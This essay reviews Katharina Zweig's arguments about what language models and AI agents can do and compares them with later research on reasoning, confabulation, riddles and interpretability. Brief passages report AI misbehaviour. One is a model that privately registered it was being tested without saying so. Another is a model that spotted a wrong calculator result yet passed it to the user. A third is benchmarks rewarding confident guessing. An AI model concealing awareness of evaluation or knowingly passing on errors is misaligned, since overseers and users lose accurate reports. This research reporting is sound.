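# Katharina Zweig on the limits of language models and the danger of AI: her claims and the later evidence

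## Who Katharina Zweig is and what she has claimed since 2019

Katharina Zweig is a German computer scientist and the author of three popular books about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do. She is a professor at RPTU, a technical university in Kaiserslautern, where she heads the Algorithm Accountability Lab, which checks decision-making software for quality and fairness. She became known for criticizing programs that score people, such as defendants, job applicants and borrowers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, she turned to the technology behind it. She thinks that it does useful work but does not understand its users in the full human sense, and that nobody should let it act in the world on a person's behalf.

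The technology has changed quickly since she wrote most of this down, so the exact wording and date of her claims matter. Some describe the chatbots of a particular year, while others concern the meaning of a word like "understand", which can't be settled just by testing a newer model.

The author note in Zweig's *Die KI war's!* (2023) outlines her career. She studied biochemistry and bioinformatics, has been a professor in Kaiserslautern since 2012, and started a degree programme there in socioinformatics, the only one of its kind in Germany. Socioinformatics treats software, its programmers and its users as a single system, on the view that nobody can understand the parts separately. From 2018 to 2020 she sat on the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI, in which members of the Bundestag work alongside outside experts. She also co-founded Trusted AI GmbH, a consultancy, and she mentions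 in the book that she and her staff were then advising two companies and a career platform on software for personnel decisions. So she does not reject such software wholesale, and she earns money from helping people choose it.

Zweig (2019) recalls in *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An Algorithm Has No Sense of Tact") that neither of her degree courses taught her statistics or the philosophy of science. She calls that gap dangerous and thinks it helps explain why so many computer scientists and engineers believe their methods extract pure, objective truth from data, when they only ever work with models.

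### Language models, agents and strong AI

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. To write an answer, it calculates which pieces could plausibly come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. Zweig (2025), in *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does the AI Know That It Knows Nothing?"), calls this the Münchhausen trick because the program builds on its own words, like the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI built on such models. GPT-4, for example, is the underlying model, and the chat version is a variant of it.

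An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal. In Zweig's example, a user gives the dates for a trip to Iceland, and the agent works out what the trip requires and makes the bookings one after another in the user's name.

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence, would be able to do every intellectual task that a human can. Zweig adds that people suspect such a machine would also have to develop consciousness, though the definition does not require it. For plain "AI", she likes the description by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, who called it the science of getting machines to do things that would take intelligence if a person did them. She points out that what counts as AI under this description changes over time. Chess computers have beaten world champions since 1997, and hardly anyone now calls them AI.

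### Where the scepticism began

Zweig's first big case was COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate whether an offender will offend again. She explains that the country holds about a fifth of the world's officially reported prisoners, and that Black Americans are roughly six times as likely to be imprisoned as white Americans. A cheap program without prejudices therefore sounded attractive.

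She compares the method to car insurance. The program uses a person's earlier arrests, types of offence, age and sex, along with answers to a questionnaire that covers such things as whether parents or siblings broke the law and whether the parents divorced early. It computes a score from these and assigns the person to a risk class. If many earlier members of that class reoffended, the program predicts that this person will too. Drivers can earn a better class by driving well, but people assessed by this program can't change whether their parents divorced.

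Zweig and her doctoral student Tobias Krafft checked how many people in the program's highest risk class reoffended. The figure was just over 70 percent for offences in general, but only about 25 percent of the people marked as likely to commit another serious act of violence did so. Zweig says the result stunned her.

It helps to be clear about what this number measures. It is the share of alarms that turn out to be right, which statisticians call precision:

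precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

Precision depends heavily on how common the predicted event is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 offenders later commit a violent crime. A program that catches 60 of those 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900 raises 240 alarms, of which 60 are correct. Its precision is only 25 percent, even though it does distinguish the two groups to some degree. How bad such a figure is therefore depends on the alternative. Zweig compares the software with guessing from the general reoffending rates, which she says would have been only slightly worse, and a court that guesses is at least aware that it is guessing. She also cites other researchers who found that laypeople predict about as well as the software.

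Zweig's work from this period makes two objections, and both appear in Deutsche Bank's *In critical areas, AI does not work today*, an undated interview that she gave after her first book came out. The first is a practical objection that better software could answer. Predictions of violent crime have a low success rate, and predicting people's behaviour is "beyond the current state of research". The second is about autonomous weapons, which she says violate the presumption of innocence. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because she says states should not use such weapons even if their decisions were 99.99 percent correct.

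### Three books

The 2019 book grew out of the COMPAS work. In it, Zweig argues that society should hand important decisions to machines only where it can trust them to follow its own cultural and moral standards, and that ordinary citizens can and should have a say in this. The AI she had in mind sorted search results, recognised half-hidden cyclists in camera images and beat the world champions at chess and Go. Language models existed (OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019), but few people outside the field had used one. She also gave strong AI a chapter, the last before the closing remarks.

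*Die KI war's!* ("It Was the AI!") followed in 2023. Zweig opens with an oral exam in which a student, about to lose his last chance at a degree, fell to his knees. He had a right to know why he had failed, and she had to be able to tell him. She wants the same right for people judged by software. They often do not get an explanation, partly because companies keep their systems secret and partly because most current AI methods do not fully show how they reach a result. Where neither the people who use a system nor the people it judges can get a satisfactory explanation, she thinks we should question the use of the system altogether, not just the single decision.

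One of her examples is the Apple Card, a credit card that the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson and his wife Jamie both applied for in November 2019. According to Zweig, he got a limit of around 1,000 dollars and she got around 50, although her credit score turned out to be higher than his. Nobody would tell them which data had made the difference. Zweig uses the case to distinguish treating someone worse on purpose from using a procedure that leaves a group worse off, whether or not anyone intended it. German readers tend to confuse the two. Zweig would start with the second, which a computer scientist can measure without knowing anybody's intentions.

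Grading is another of Zweig's recurring examples. Groß and Jordan's *KI-Realitäten/AI Realities* includes a chapter by Zweig and Jan Georg Schneider on the e-rater, a program that scores essays. Many of her later arguments about language models have the same form as the chapter's title, "Grade Prediction Is Not Grading". The machine produces something that looks like the result of a human activity, but she denies that it has carried out the activity.

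ChatGPT was new when the 2023 book came out, and the book has one chapter on it, about a journalist whom the chatbot had described as Hitler's right-hand man. Most of the other cases involve older kinds of software, including a face recognition system and the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

Only the third book, published in September 2025, is about language models from start to finish. In it, Zweig wants to find accurate words for what these programs do, give readers a feel for what they do reliably, and argue that nobody should send out agents built on this technology to act in the real world. She advises readers never to entrust a credit card to such an agent. She writes that the programs do not master, in the full human sense, any of the abilities their makers promise, and she puts a tilde in front of verbs such as ~understand to mark the difference.

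Zweig is also impressed by some of what language models can do. Over the Christmas holidays of 2022 she had ChatGPT draft a thank-you letter from her daughter to the girl's godmother, a family friend. The draft used the formal German "Sie", which no child would use to her godmother. Zweig asked for the informal "du", which also meant changing other pronouns and the verbs, and to her great astonishment the program got every one of them right. Later in the book she calls a demonstration of GPT-4o extremely impressive. In it a blind man uses the system, through his phone's camera, to spot a free taxi and wave it down. She also says that most of what the machines do is not extremely far from the human activity.

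The book's material is somewhat older than its cover date suggests. Zweig describes the book as a journey through the 24 months since the release of what she calls ChatGPT-3, which, counted from November 2022, end in late 2024. She says the ChatGPT blunders in her opening chapters, including the court cases it invented for an American lawyer, come from version 3.5. The "new" version that so impressed her, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month before the book went on sale. She had seen the direction of development, though, as she includes a chapter on chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. She openly says that she is no expert in linguistics or cognition, that she chose studies that formed a coherent picture for her, and that a book of this kind cannot be free of errors.

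### Interviews in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Zweig appeared live at a podcast festival for Beats & Bones' *Wird KI den Menschen überflügeln, Katharina Zweig?* ("Will AI Surpass Humans?"). The conversation covered how language models work, medicine and the human psyche.

Zweig returned to her old subject in SAATKORN's *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, an episode of a German HR podcast that was online by April 2026. Choosing whom to hire involves value judgements, and she thinks machines are least suited to such decisions. The episode notes also quote her as saying, "We read intelligence into the machine, though it has none." This is blunter than anything in the opening chapters of her 2025 book, where she grants that machines have parts of the human abilities. The difference may only be because she was speaking in conversation, whereas she had time to revise the book.

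The same notes include a forecast attributed to Zweig, but the wording is the host's and should be read with care. In the English version, she "is convinced that the current language model hype will collapse", while the German version says only that the hype might not be sustainable. Both versions add that she sees this as a danger to other, more valuable work on AI. Either version is compatible with what she wrote in 2025, that language models are here to stay, because a technology can outlast the excitement about it.

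### What could prove her wrong

Zweig's claims are of different kinds, and later models bear on each kind differently.

When Zweig reports that a chatbot invented a court case, the report is true or false of that chatbot. A 2026 model that invents nothing would make the report old but would not refute it, though it could refute the inference that programs of this type will always fail in this way. Events can refute a forecast only if it has a date, because a collapse predicted without one could always still come. In the Deutsche Bank interview, Zweig predicted many fraud attempts with AI "in the next few years", which anyone can now check.

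Conceptual claims depend on what a word means. If understanding requires more than correct behaviour, correct behaviour alone can't show that a machine understands, and a critic has to dispute the requirement. If correct behaviour is enough, the claim that machines don't understand is an ordinary report, and correct behaviour by newer models counts fully against it. Advice is neither true nor false, but the reasons for it can be. Zweig says that one can trust an agent only if it understands the task and can think about it. Evidence that agents work reliably without understanding would therefore weaken her advice but not her view of understanding.

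Some entries in the table don't fit their categories well. For example, her remark that fear of AI reveals more about people than about the systems fits "conceptual" only loosely, because it is a diagnosis of the people who are afraid.

| Date and source | Claim (her German in translation) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Zweig | Of those flagged for serious crime, "only one in four" commits one | Report |
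| After the 2019 book, Deutsche Bank | For "evaluating or even predicting human behaviour, AI does not work today" | Report |
| 2023, Zweig | There are "fundamental reasons" why we cannot understand machine decisions | Conceptual |
| 2023, Zweig | Many systems that judge people will arrive in firms, schools and public offices "in the next few years" | Forecast |
| 2025, Zweig | "They can neither summarise nor compare, can neither understand nor judge us" (in the full human sense) | Conceptual, partly report |
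| 2025, Zweig | Your credit card is "never" something to entrust to these systems | Advice |
| 2025, Zweig | Language models "will not disappear again" and, well used, will change an enormous amount | Forecast |
| 2025, Zweig | That people have long thought AI dangerous has "more to do with us as humans" than with the systems | Conceptual, loosely |
| By April 2026, SAATKORN | "We read intelligence into the machine, though it has none" | Conceptual |
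| By April 2026, SAATKORN | The language model hype "will collapse" (English notes) or might not be sustainable (German notes) | Forecast, in the host's words |

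## Do language models understand, and do they know what they do not know?

Zweig asked herself whether ChatGPT had understood her when it changed the thank-you letter to her daughter's godmother from formal to informal address without a mistake. She writes that the result hardly allowed any other conclusion. If a person had made the change, she would say they understood her, knew a good deal of German and had at least a minimum of intelligence. She doesn't quite say this of ChatGPT, which puts her between two camps of experts.

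### Parrots, thinkers and the tilde

The smaller camp holds that language models are "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase in 2021 for programs that string words together according to how people usually combine them, without any reference to what the words mean. The best argument for this view is that a language model learns by predicting text, and nobody checks during training whether it connects the word "rabbit" to an animal. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they assume that somebody meant something by a fluent sentence. Sarah Spiekermann takes the same view in *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview in the Austrian news magazine Profil. She says the models can really only associate, and compares them to a student who knows little but bluffs eloquently in an oral exam.

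For the larger camp, Zweig cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In June 2023 he wondered whether many reasonable people still believed that language models were just parrots. He had the impression that after GPT-4 most of them had switched to saying that the technology works but is too dangerous. He also said that GPT-4 could reason to some extent. Zweig points out that Altman has interests of his own, and that the English word "reasoning" covers everything from mathematical deduction to mulling something over. But his side also has an argument that doesn't depend on him. Nobody can look into another person's head, so we judge whether people understand us by what they do. Anyone who accepts the corrected letter as a sign of understanding from a person, but not from a machine, has to explain the difference.

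Zweig answers that the machines have parts of the human abilities but none of them in full. She marks this with a tilde, which scientists use for "approximately" or "the same except for a few factors". The computer ~understood her request about the letter, because it made every change she wanted. Her daughter, making the same changes, would also have known who the godmother was and why the formal "Sie" would sound absurd to her. Zweig uses the tilde for failures too. When ChatGPT called the journalist Hitler's right-hand man, it ~confused him with his uncle. It also ~made up a prison term for the Australian politician Brian Hood, who had in fact exposed the corruption in question.

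The tilde is a good habit, because it lets a writer report what a program did without deciding what went on inside it. But it combines two claims, that the machine does the thing differently and that it does it less well. Zweig makes the second claim outright when she writes that none of the machine versions equals human performance. Better results can disprove that claim one task at a time, but the first can remain true however much the results improve. The tilde also doesn't show how far a machine falls short of a human. Zweig recalls a type of translation program from the 1980s that turned a German idiom for "that doesn't suit me at all" into "That does not usually suit me in the stuff". The word "~translate" covers both that program and a current model that gets the idiom right.

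Zweig's blunter remark in the SAATKORN podcast, that the machine has no intelligence, is hard to reconcile with her statement that it has parts of understanding and judgement, which would seem to require at least a little intelligence. The two statements are consistent only if intelligence is an inner quality, separate from performance. Minsky's description of AI, which she likes, allows for this because it concerns only what machines do. The English notes for the same episode also quote a milder version, "AI does not know that it knows nothing", which is close to the title of her book. The difference between the two versions is only weak evidence that she changed her mind.

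The other half of the remark, that people read intelligence into the machine, has good support. In Heidelberg University's *In Conversation* (2025), the linguists Ekkehard Felder and Marcel Kückelhaus report from their exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini that the chatbots' wording makes them look like conscious partners, so users are not solely to blame. But this does not show that the models understand nothing, because people can overrate an ability that exists, as dog owners often do with their dogs' understanding.

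### The octopus, the Chinese room and the simplest explanation

Zweig's 2025 book has a chapter on each of two thought experiments that critics use against the larger camp. One of them, the octopus, comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. Eppler and Heil's summary in *Nicht in der Welt* gives the paper's premise as the idea that meaning is a relation linking the form of an expression to what a speaker wants to communicate and to something outside language.

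In the story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies so well that it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the two. Small talk goes well, but then the other castaway meets an angry bear, has only some sticks, and asks for help. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

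This prediction has held up poorly for language models. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a model learns from much of what people have written, including advice about bears, and a current chatbot will give usable suggestions. The premise about meaning is harder to refute. Someone can give good advice about bears from a book without connecting the words to any actual bear. The grounding problem is whether a system that learns only from text can connect words to the things they stand for. But many systems now learn from more than text. In the demonstration that impressed Zweig most, GPT-4o connected the word "taxi" to a particular car in the street, at least well enough for a blind man to wave it down. Bender and Koller could answer that pixels are just more data and that the program still has no intention of communicating anything, but this would shift the argument from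 reference to intention.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is more radical. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People push Chinese questions under the door, he looks up the shapes in the book, and he pushes back the shapes it prescribes. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could learn the book by heart and still not understand Chinese. People have argued about this for more than forty years, and a better chatbot can't settle it, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect.

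Both stories also rest on a stipulation about what is inside. Searle says that the book contains only rules for matching shapes. But nobody wrote a language model's rule book. Training produced it, and we can't infer what methods the network has learned from the aim of training, which is to predict the next word. We have to examine the network itself to find out.

The principle of parsimony, which gives another of Zweig's chapters its title, seems to offer a shortcut, which is to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. If a model solves a well-known riddle, it may have understood it, or the solution may have been in its training text. The second explanation assumes less. A famous precedent is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, and Zweig named a chapter of her 2023 book after him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans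 failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's posture.

But simplicity only helped Pfungst choose what to test, and it took an experiment to settle the matter. The best explanation also depends on how many successes it has to cover. A stored sentence is the simplest explanation of one correct answer, but it explains the thank-you letter poorly, because nobody had written that letter before. A separate memory for each of millions of new requests would be the most complicated hypothesis of all.

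### Looking inside the network

The nearest thing to Pfungst's experiment is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they usually seem to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often represent one recognisable concept each. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They then suppressed or activated these features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

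Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Tracing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", although a direct shortcut also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended partly on an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and not only on a memorised sentence.

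They also looked at rhymes. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and interfering with them there changed the ending. So a program that produces one word at a time can still prepare for a word several steps ahead. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

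Other results suggest that the model reuses its methods. A published review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The feature was active when the model calculated 36 + 59, and also when it worked out the year of a citation or filled in a spreadsheet. Willison (2025) highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages runs through similar circuits. Parsimony favours the richer explanation here, because one shared method is simpler than many separate memories.

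These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the claim that such a model can only repeat familiar word sequences.

Spiekermann's version is harder to refute, because a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin could count as two associations in a row. But if "association" covers steps that a model combines, reuses in new settings and prepares in advance, her claim that models only associate no longer excludes much of what other people call reasoning. Researchers can establish by experiment whether a hidden step exists, causes the answer and carries over to new cases, but not whether "understand" also requires contact with the world, intentions or consciousness, so someone who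 requires consciousness can accept every result about Dallas and still put a tilde in front of the verb.

### Does the machine know that it knows nothing?

The question in the title of Zweig's book is easier to test, since a system that recognises its ignorance should decline to answer. When a model gives a false answer instead, Zweig objects to calling it a "hallucination". Following the psychologist Alessia McGowan and her co-authors, she explains that people who hallucinate perceive something that isn't there, whereas patients who confabulate make things up and believe them at that moment. She therefore prefers "confabulation" for models, defined as generating text that is clearly false. Her definition wisely leaves out the patient's belief, because whether a model "believes" its false answers is part of what needs explaining.

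Researchers also define hallucination differently. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an influential mathematical account from 2024, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. A correct new discovery would count as a hallucination under that definition, but not under Zweig's.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use "hallucinations" to mean plausible falsehoods, as Zweig does. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

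Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. To produce a true statement, a model must in effect tell true candidates from false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities serve to sort them. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

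err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, is the error in the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass the threshold. According to the paper, initial training keeps δ small. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right date, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3 percent (leaving aside the answer "I don't know"). If a model with a negligible δ sorted 10 percent of birthday statements wrongly, it would generate false ones at least 19.7 percent of the time.

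A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so its accuracy on them depends on how often each one appears in the training text. If 20 percent of those birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning comes from an old statistical method that uses the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed.

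The proof partly supports Zweig, because it implies that confabulation is an expected product of training and not a passing defect of ChatGPT 3.5. But it does not support the idea that predicting word by word causes confabulation, since it applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of language. The paper also notes that people produce one word at a time. The proof also does not show that errors are inevitable, since a program that always answers "I don't know" never makes one.

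Later training often aims to reduce such errors but doesn't remove them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of getting a date right can therefore expect 0.3 points from guessing and zero from answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and declining to answer would be the better choice. Spiekermann and Kalai both compare the models to bluffing students, but she takes the bluffing as a sign that they can't know anything, while he and his colleagues say that the tests reward it.

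Models do show some internal signs of what they know and don't know, as we would expect if the exam is at fault. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was correct. Lindsey and colleagues report primitive "metacognitive" circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the extent of the model's own knowledge. According to the review of their paper, the model declines to answer by default, as if every name were unfamiliar. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch off the refusal. The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. In the review's example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then makes something up.

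A model can also detect an error without reporting it. Max Planck Forschung (2026), the magazine of Germany's Max Planck Society, describes a model that received a result from a calculator and checked it with a rough estimate. It concluded that the calculator must be wrong and considered telling the user, but then reasoned that the user might know better and passed the result on. Someone who saw only the answer would have thought that the model hadn't detected the error.

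In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a related gap between a model's internal activity and its output. They trained one copy of a model to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers caution that the training doesn't directly reward faithful translations, so they checked such findings by other methods.

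On the question in Zweig's title, models have some information about their own ignorance, but their answers don't reliably reflect it. One can measure how often they do by taking the questions a model would get wrong and counting the share it declines to answer. That share can't be calculated from the birthday example or the calculator story. Kalai and colleagues quote a 2025 survey of the field which found that tests for hallucination "have struggled to gain traction", and they argue that developers will have little reason to raise the share until the main benchmarks stop penalising "I don't know".

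### Are there fundamental reasons why nobody can understand a machine's decision?

In her 2023 book, Zweig announced that she would show "fundamental reasons" why we cannot understand machine decisions. If she meant that the workings of a network must remain opaque, the Dallas experiment is a small counterexample, because the researchers found out how the model reached an answer and could change it on purpose. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved tool in *Circuits Updates* for reading the concepts a model uses in its intermediate steps, though they ask readers to treat it as a preliminary result. In the same month, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but called this a working hypothesis. Part of the evidence is that almost no neuron in the last layer of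 an early image-recognition network was easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary design improvements.

Understanding most of the parts is still far from understanding a decision. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*). Two leading teams have since adopted more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their group at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully and now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

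Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating internal activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring, though not as the main safeguard. Such methods are also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may explain less and less of what it does. Zweig's claim holds up well as a description of practice, since nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches a given decision. The word "fundamental" goes further than this evidence, which shows a hard problem and partial progress.

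But she may have meant something else. The part of the book meant to supply the reasons deals with grades, blocked accounts, suspected terrorists and whether anyone can ever automate value judgements. People want such decisions justified, and knowing what caused a decision does not justify it. If researchers could trace every step by which a program failed an essay, the student would know what produced the grade but not whether the essay deserved it. To show that it did, somebody has to name a standard, defend it and answer objections, as Zweig had to do for the student who fell to his knees. Better interpretability would help her check whether a program had applied her standard, but she would still have to defend the standard herself.

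## Failed tasks and untrustworthy agents: her examples against later models

Zweig's 2025 book has a chapter called "What language models can't do today". It starts with the question of who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, then moves to a puzzle that is no longer a puzzle. A later chapter is devoted to long multiplication. The word "today" was prudent, because anyone can try such tasks on newer models, and researchers have done so.

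### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but it couldn't say who Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, checked how common this was. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the parent 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name instead, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

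Results from questions about celebrities are hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented some people and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with each fact in 30 wordings. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, giving the work and asking for its composer, the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time. When the training sentences had put the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

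The trouble disappears when the prompt states that A is B, because GPT-4 can then correctly answer what B is. The model could draw the inference but had trouble recalling the fact.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models for this difference, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and no search engine or other tools. They first checked whether each model could complete the original passage, to separate facts it had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74 percent when the order was reversed. Switching reasoning on cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the models.

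GPT-5 came out a month before Zweig's book, so her first example was already becoming outdated when the book was published. Most of the remaining gap closes when models write out their reasoning. It is harder to tell how much the models themselves have improved since GPT-4, because facts from Wikipedia articles are different test material from the parents of celebrities.

The weakness in training is still there, though. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned randomly paired names in one direction only, such as who Alice's husband is. Its accuracy on the reversed questions stayed at zero. When the researchers added training examples saying that "the wife of Alice's husband" is Alice, which would teach a person nothing, accuracy rose to nearly 50 percent.

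The Pfeiffer question is no longer much use as a test, because so many texts have discussed it that a model could have memorized the answer in both directions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses GPT-4's failure on the question as its example.

### Puzzles that are no longer puzzles

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday, but a model that matches the question to the riddle may still mention the horse.

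The best recent evidence for Zweig's second example comes from Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version ten times. They got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right, but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. The 100 human adults did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 percent right, compared with 50.5 percent of the originals. The overall averages don't show this difference because they were close, at 67.9 percent for the models and 65.8 percent for the people.

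The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by showing each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. This supports the simplest explanation, that the model is repeating something it has read.

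But Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent right across both kinds and usually recognized when there was no trick, so the failure isn't built into language models. The researchers report that they ran all nine models without reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results don't show how the same models do when they can think the question through. There is some excuse for looking for a trick when somebody describes an ordinary event and asks how it is possible, but people did so in only 11.6 percent of the altered riddles, compared with about half for the models.

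Probability puzzles give similar results. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved most classic paradoxes almost perfectly, but their scores fell by more than 20 percent on average when the researchers disguised the problems without changing the mathematics. In the Monty Hall problem, one of these classics, a player picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. Small changes to the rules can make switching the wrong choice. If the host offers a switch only to players who have picked the car, for example, switching always loses. When the researchers gave the models a version where switching was wrong, several still recommended it.

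### Long multiplication

To multiply 347 by 286 on paper, we do three short multiplications and add up the results:

347 × 6 = 2,082
347 × 80 = 27,760
347 × 200 = 69,400
total = 99,242

A model that answers straight away has to produce the first 9 before writing any of this down. This is harder than it looks, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of the question. Replacing 286 with 289 changes the result to 100,283, which starts with 1 and is one digit longer.

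In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time when they asked for the answer directly. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tried longer numbers. GPT-4o struggled once both numbers had more than four digits, whereas o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did reasonably well up to about nine digits. o1 did better mostly because it wrote out the steps. Deng also pointed out that even a small model can learn to multiply long numbers without writing out the steps, if its training gradually removes them.

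Current chatbots can use a calculator, so in practice long multiplication is no longer a problem for a user who wants the right answer. In Hergersberg's (2026) interview *Die Grundlagen der KI-Systeme sind wackelig*, Krishna Gummadi, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, explains that models now call on hundreds of such tools. The model only has to call the calculator when needed, copy the numbers correctly and check the result. The last step can still go wrong, as with the model that detected a nonsensical result from its calculator and passed it on anyway.

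### The credit card argument

Zweig's warning about agents could hold even if all three examples no longer do, because she gives a separate argument for it. An agent booking the trip to Iceland has to choose the steps itself, and a user can trust it to choose the right ones only if it can understand the user and think about the task. Zweig argues that language models can do neither in the full human sense, so nobody should ever give one a credit card.

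I would dispute the link between trust and understanding.

 

On one view, an agent earns trust through measured reliability, whatever "understanding" means, and limits and checks guard against the remaining failures. We trust lifts this way, without asking whether they understand which floor we want, because they have a good record, inspectors check them and they have brakes in case the cable breaks. Zweig accepts part of this view, since one aim of her book is to teach readers what language models do reliably, and they could do nothing reliably if that took full understanding.

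The best reply on her behalf is that a lift has one job, whereas an agent has to handle situations nobody tested. Suppose the trip to Iceland is for a funeral. A friend booking it wouldn't pick the cheaper flight that lands a day late, even if nobody had said the date was fixed. We couldn't judge from an agent's success rate on ordinary holidays whether it would realise that the date was fixed.

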